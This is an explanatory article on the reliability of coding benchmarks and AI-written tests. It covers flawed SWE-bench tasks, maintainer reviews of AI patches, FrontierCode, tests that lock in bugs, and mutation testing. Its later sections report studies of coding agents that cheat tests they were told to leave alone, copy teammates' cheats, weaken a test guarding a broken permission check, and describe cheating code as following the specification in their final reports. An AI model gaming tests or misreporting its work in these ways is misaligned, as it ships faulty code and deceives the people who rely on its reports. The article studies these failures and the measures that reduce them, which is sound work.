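A benchmark's developers can drop a flawed task or repair it. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) shows how hard repair is. The paper concerns SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training AI systems, in which a flawed test penalizes a model for a correct fix. Two AI systems, one built on Claude Opus 5.5 and one on GPT-6.1 Sol, audited 2,265 tasks. To call a test too strict, an AI system had to write an alternative fix that the test rejected when run. The only matter of judgment was whether the alternative was reasonable.

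The systems tried to repair such tasks by adding the missing requirement to the description without giving away the solution. Two models checked each repair for leaks, and the repaired task had to pass the whole audit again. Only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded. If the test requires a function named `get_annotation`, the description has to include that name, and every such detail reveals something about the human fix.

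By November 2026 researchers had also produced a corrected successor, SWE-Bench Pro Verified. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), a paper on detecting tests that require too much, cites it.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Even perfect tests check only behavior, while maintainers also care whether others can read and extend the code. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch.

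Maintainers' judgments vary, so METR also had them review 47 human patches that their projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the AI systems' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model whose patches they would merge 34% of the time gets 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and they would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the tests.

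Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others were false passes, meaning they passed all the tests but broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem.

METR lists several limits of its study. The AI systems had one attempt, while a human contributor can revise a patch after review. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rate for current models may be quite different. The reviewers also had no automatic checks to run.

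The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks, but the samples are very different and METR asked a stricter question. A patch that works but lacks a warning the maintainers want is correct by OpenAI's standard, but the maintainers would not consider it ready to merge.

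Cognition, the company that sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode around this question. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria, some of which are *blockers*, which a change must meet for a maintainer to accept it. A solution that fails a blocker scores zero, and any other gets a weighted sum of the criteria it meets.

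Several of the criteria address faults that the audits had found:

- If a solution is sound but uses different names, a language model adapts the tests to it, so that a missing `get_annotation` would not matter.
- The AI system has to write tests of its own, and these must fail on the old code.
- Before a task is released, its author writes a lazy solution to see whether it passes, and an unusual but valid one to see whether it fails.

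Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro but describe it in one place as fewer false passes and in another as fewer errors of both kinds.

Version 2.0 has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. The table shows scores from Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), each at the model's best setting.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
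| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November Anthropic reported 49.1% on version 2.0 for its newer Claude Fable 5.2.

These scores depend on opinions about good code. In one task, the AI system has to write a function `LOG_WARNING()` and use it wherever the program prints a warning. For a warning of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly, roughly like this:

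```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Use it with care.\n";
```

The output is the same as if every line had gone through `LOG_WARNING()`, but the solution fails a blocker and scores zero. The maintainer has a good reason for this requirement, since the lines would end up in different places if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` prints. In a real review, however, the maintainer would leave a comment and the contributor would correct the line in a minute.

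Like narrow tests, FrontierCode thus rejects working code for reasons the task does not state. Cognition defends this on the grounds that it requires only what an agent can infer from the instructions and the existing code. Nobody could infer the name `get_annotation`, but a careful programmer might see why a warning should not be split. The maintainer has to decide the cases in between, and METR's reviewers accepted only 68% of the changes their own projects had merged.

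Outsiders can check little of this because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the benchmark "Not enough info" and relies on Cognition's own results. Cognition also has its own model, SWE-2, in the ranking (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). SWE-2 fell from third to fifth among the models in the table when Cognition introduced version 2.0, so there is no sign that the company designed the new tasks to favor its own model.

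### How long the flaws went unnoticed

| Flaw | Time from release to discovery | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench: tests reject valid fixes | under a year | OpenAI's screening by 93 programmers |
| SWE-bench Verified: tests accept wrong patches | under a year | Researchers who added tests |
| SWE-bench Verified: tests reject valid fixes | 18 months | OpenAI's review of repeated failures |
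| SWE-Bench Pro: both | about five months | A blogger's audit with Claude |

People knew for some time that SWE-bench Verified had errors, but they underestimated how many. An earlier Epoch AI review estimated the error rate at 5% to 10% and called it relatively low. OpenAI later identified flawed tasks that make up at least 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*.

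The tests that rejected valid fixes were discovered because models kept failing them, and the company behind the models had a reason to find out why. While scores were low, it was hard to tell flawed tasks from difficult ones. GPT-4o solved about a third of the tasks when the benchmark came out in August 2024, so a few dozen impossible ones made little difference. By 2026, they made up a large part of the tasks that models still failed.

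When a wrong patch passes its tests, nobody has a reason to check it. Researchers found such patches by adding tests, and METR found them by asking maintainers to review patches. Developers whose models benefit from a lenient test also have little reason to report it.

Audits take much less work with AI. The blogger examined 100 tasks within a day of OpenAI's recommendation, and OpenAI notes that models can now find faults that previously took too much effort to search for. Repairs are slower. A reader of the post audited all of SWE-Bench Pro and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, mostly because of vague descriptions and narrow tests. The reader reported this to the maintainers and got no reply.

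## AI agents that write or cheat the tests

People wrote the tests in SWE-bench, and the AI systems could not see them. In everyday work, a coding agent can usually read the tests and often writes them too. If the agent misreads the task, it can make the same mistake in both the code and the tests, much as a model can when it writes both a program and its specification. An agent can also make the tests pass without doing the task.

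### One misreading in both code and tests

Suppose a shop wants a function that charges 5 euros for shipping, or nothing on orders of 50 euros or more. A model reads this as "more than 50 euros" and writes the function with two tests:

```python
def shipping(total):
    return 0 if total > 50 else 5

assert shipping(51) == 0
assert shipping(50) == 5
```

Both tests pass, and they cover the boundary between the two prices, as a careful tester would. But the code charges a customer who spends exactly 50 euros for shipping that should be free, and the second test would fail if this were fixed.

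In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much a model's own faulty code affects its tests. Five models wrote ten solutions to each task in three collections of Python problems. The researchers kept the programs that gave wrong answers, except those whose faults were easy to detect. The models' tests exposed the fault about 14% of the time when they wrote them after the faulty code, and 25% of the time when they wrote them first, from the task description alone. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference.

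Even the tests written first missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers chose hard faults and mostly small models, such as GPT-5-mini, so the best current models probably catch more. The difference between tests written first and tests written later is more informative than either rate alone.

The same thing happens with bugs that people wrote. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) had 11 models write tests for 318 methods from open-source Java projects, each with a real bug and a known fix, and ran the tests on both versions. One method compares two pieces of text and should return "equal" when the same text is stored in two different kinds of object. The buggy version returned "not equal", and a model that saw this code wrote a test requiring that answer. Overall, models that saw the buggy code wrote more tests that required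 the buggy behavior, and fewer that exposed it, than models that saw the fixed code.

Zhao and colleagues reduced the problem by having a model describe what a method is supposed to do and then write the tests from that description, without seeing the code. Including the code in the prompt removed most of the benefit. On correct code, their approach produced about as many false alarms as the usual one. However, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that describing the intended behavior helps only slightly, and that people still have to check the expected results. A description that a model derives from buggy code can also include the bug, so a description from the person who wants the program is safer.

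### Mutation testing

Developers often judge a test suite by its *coverage*, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. But a suite can run every line without checking any result, as *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) points out. In *mutation testing*, a stricter measure, a tool makes small changes to the program, such as replacing `>` with `>=`, and runs the tests on each altered copy, called a *mutant*. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that make at least one test fail.

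The table shows this applied to the shipping function, once with tests for orders of 80 and 20 euros and once with the model's own tests.

| Change to the program | Tests at 80 and 20 euros | Tests at 51 and 50 euros |
|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `>=` | missed | caught |
| `>` becomes `<` | caught | caught |
| 50 becomes 51 | missed | caught |
| 5 becomes 6 | caught | caught |
| Mutation score | 2 of 4 (50%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

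The model's tests get a perfect mutation score, although the program is wrong. The mutant with `>=` is the program the shop wanted, and rejecting it raises the suite's score. A high mutation score means that most changes to the program's behavior would make a test fail, whether or not that behavior is right.

The score is also hard to calculate exactly, because some mutants behave the same as the original program and no test can catch them. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted errors in functions that 50 pull requests had changed in SciPy, a scientific software library. The project's own tests caught 12,032 of the 20,544 mutants, a score of 58.6%. An AI model wrote tests that caught another 3,483. If the remaining 5,029 all behave the same as the original program, the score is 12,032 out of 15,515, or 77.6%.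 The true score is between these two figures.

### Tests that lock in a fault

Charoosaei and colleagues used the mutants that had escaped the project's tests to simulate a common situation in which a developer submits a faulty change, asks an AI model for more tests and accepts them without reading them. The study covered 145 pull requests from SciPy, the quantum-computing framework Qiskit and the data library pandas. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the faulty code but not the correct version.

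Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the generated tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% did the reverse, exposing the fault. The other tests gave the same result on both versions. The procedure, which is typical of such tools, is partly to blame. Whenever a test failed on the faulty code, the model had to revise it, up to a limit, even though the failure could have been a sign of the fault.

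Between 83% and 91% of the tests that required a fault still required it at the end of the study, after up to 49 later pull requests. The developers' own later tests caught 36% of these faults in SciPy but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas. When someone fixes such a fault, the AI-written test fails, and the developer has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong.

### Measuring cheating with impossible tasks

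*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models cheat. It takes tasks from existing benchmarks and changes their tests to contradict the instructions. One version of each task has a single wrong expected result, and the other has an added test that contradicts an existing one. No correct program can pass, so every pass reveals cheating. The models could read and edit the tests, but the instructions told them to leave the tests unchanged and to stop and report any that were wrong.

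GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests expected one wrong result and on 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. On short programming-contest problems whose tests expected one wrong result, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. More capable models generally cheated more.

According to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), the benchmark's changes broke the test files in 54 of 348 SWE-bench tasks with one wrong result and in 66 of 348 with contradictory tests. Some of the files no longer compiled, for example. Rates for the full set are therefore approximate.

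Two studies from autumn 2026 tested newer models. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) used the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) used 20 new small Python tasks, each with one test that contradicts the specification, and ran each model 120 times.

| Model | Study | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | Liang and colleagues | 28% to 30% |
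| Claude Fable 5 | Liang and colleagues | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ozer and Nti | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ozer and Nti | 86% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Ozer and Nti | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | Ozer and Nti | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ozer and Nti | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Ozer and Nti | 0% |

The two studies can't be compared directly, because the tasks and instructions differ. Ozer and Nti told the models to follow the specification and also that a task counts as accepted when all tests pass, without saying which matters more. One could therefore argue that a model that satisfies the wrong test is choosing between two instructions, not cheating. This is a fair defense of Kimi K3, which clearly explained the conflict in 70 of its 83 cheating runs, but not of Gemini 3.6 Flash, which never did so in 120. Overall, the models that cheated recognized the conflict in their reasoning in 97% of the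 cheating runs but clearly explained it in their final reports in only 30%.

Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for testing it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each faced 200 hypothetical dilemmas and never chose a shortcut.

Cheating also distorts ordinary benchmarks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined SWE-Bench Pro tasks that models had passed. Claude Fable 5 had broken the rules on 36 of 49, and its successor, Fable 5.1, on 4 of 36. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol had broken them on 71 of 104 and GPT-6 Astra on 0 of 96. The samples are small, but they suggest that developers can greatly reduce cheating from one model to the next. Fable 5.1 also passed fewer tasks than Fable 5, 36 of 70 against 52, so cheating probably accounted for part of the older model's score.

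Cheating can greatly raise a model's score. A model's *time horizon* is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

Notes from legitimate test repairs can also lead models to cheat later. Liang and colleagues had models repair ten outdated tests and keep notes on what they learned. With these notes, Opus 4.8 cheated on 74% of the ImpossibleBench tasks, compared with 29% without them. Fable 5's rate barely changed, from 18% to 19%. The researchers then gave the models 50 cases in which the test was right and a safeguard, such as a permission check, was broken. The models could not edit the safeguard, so the right response was to leave the test failing and report the problem. In 82% of runs with its notes, Sonnet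 5 changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 3% of runs without them.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Coding agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to find out whether cheating spreads this way. The agents worked on contest problems from ImpossibleBench, each with one wrong test. Their instructions forbade getting around the tests but let them abort and explain why the task was impossible.

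In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions. An automatic check labeled a submission "accepted" if it passed all the visible tests, including the wrong one. The check therefore accepted cheats and rejected correct programs.

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The team instructions alone had an effect. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not told this.

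These numbers come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which accounts for about four fifths of all the agents. A single accepted cheat also had a large effect on two other OpenAI models, with gpt-4.1 going from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the wrong test every time. The ranking of the models may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another experiment in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

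Agents could have copied an accepted cheat because its acceptance implied permission or because it showed them how to pass, since correct programs always failed and only the cheat passed. To separate these explanations, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. The share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Permission therefore matters, but most agents copied the cheat even without it.

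Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. Nothing in these networks was labeled accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Among agents that received no warnings from honest neighbors, the cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later.

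The cheating habit carried over to a new problem only under some conditions. When the same conversation continued with a new problem and an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

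### What reduced the cheating

| Measure | Model and setting | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions to stop and report wrong tests (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5, contest problems | 92% | 1% |
| Similar instructions (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5, SWE-bench tasks | 66% | 54% |
| A way to hand the task to a person (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5, SWE-bench tasks | 54% | 9% |
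| One sentence giving the specification priority (Ozer and Nti) | the five models that had cheated | 88% | 0% |
| A note that a human auditor reviews all changes (Ozer and Nti) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| One warning from an honest teammate (Vaid) | gpt-5.6-luna | 76% | 15% |
| Two warnings (Vaid) | gpt-5.6-luna | 76% | 3% |

Clear instructions worked best on small problems. On SWE-bench tasks, which involve several files, GPT-5 still cheated more than half the time under strict instructions. Letting GPT-5 stop and flag the task for a person reduced cheating much more, but this option had far less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The auditor's note reduced Kimi K3's cheating rate from 95% to 43% but had no effect on Qwen or DeepSeek.

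Warnings have to come early. In another of Vaid's experiments, 20% of the agents cheated after a warning when the record did not label the cheat, but 82% cheated after the same warning when the record already labeled it accepted.

In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks, which were possible to solve. One likely reason is that tests often require details missing from the task description, as the audits of SWE-bench Verified found, and agents that can read the tests can find those details there. Task descriptions therefore need to be complete when tests are hidden. Vaid also recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, but did not try this.

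Giving agents read-only access to the tests is a compromise that restored the models' performance on the original tasks and prevented cheating by editing the tests. However, in 440 of the 467 cheating runs that Ozer and Nti recorded, the agent had not edited the tests.

### When AI also reviews the code

An independent reviewer could catch what the tests miss. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer that read the submitted code approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly always labeled as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one cheated too. If the reviewer rejected these new cheats just as reliably, few would reach the finished program, but the agents would waste much of their effort.

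Larger programs are harder to review. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models from 2025 look for cheating in records of the agents' work. The models found 86% to 89% of the cheats on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, partly because they accepted the agents' plausible explanations.

Using more reviewers does not settle whether a model cheated, either. In *ProgramBench* (2026), models rebuild existing programs from scratch. When the models had internet access, nine AI judges from three model families decided by majority vote whether the models had cheated. For the three strongest models, the judges flagged 20% to 36% of the tasks but disagreed with one another on 40% to 57%.

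A reviewer can also share the agent's misreading, because someone who sees only the shipping function and its tests will find that they agree. The reviewer needs the shop's original request and should probably work out the expected results from it before opening the code. Konstantinou and colleagues' results support this order for writing tests, although they did not study reviewers. The agent's own report is unreliable, because 22% of the reports on cheating runs in Ozer and Nti's study presented the code as following the specification.

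There is little evidence from deployed projects. A forum post, *Your AIs don't do what you want*, describes a collection of more than 3,000 examples of such cheating in everyday use, with damage ranging from minor inconvenience to thousands of dollars. The examples show that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but not how common it is. Charoosaei and colleagues worked with real projects, but they planted the faults and assumed that nobody read the tests.

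The cheating rates in the controlled experiments apply when a test contradicts the task, and nobody appears to have measured how often agents encounter such tests in practice. Tests that require more than the task does, like the narrow ones in SWE-bench Verified, put an agent in a similar position. A company could estimate its own cheating rate by taking a random sample of the AI-written changes it has accepted and having people who have not seen the code write new tests for them.
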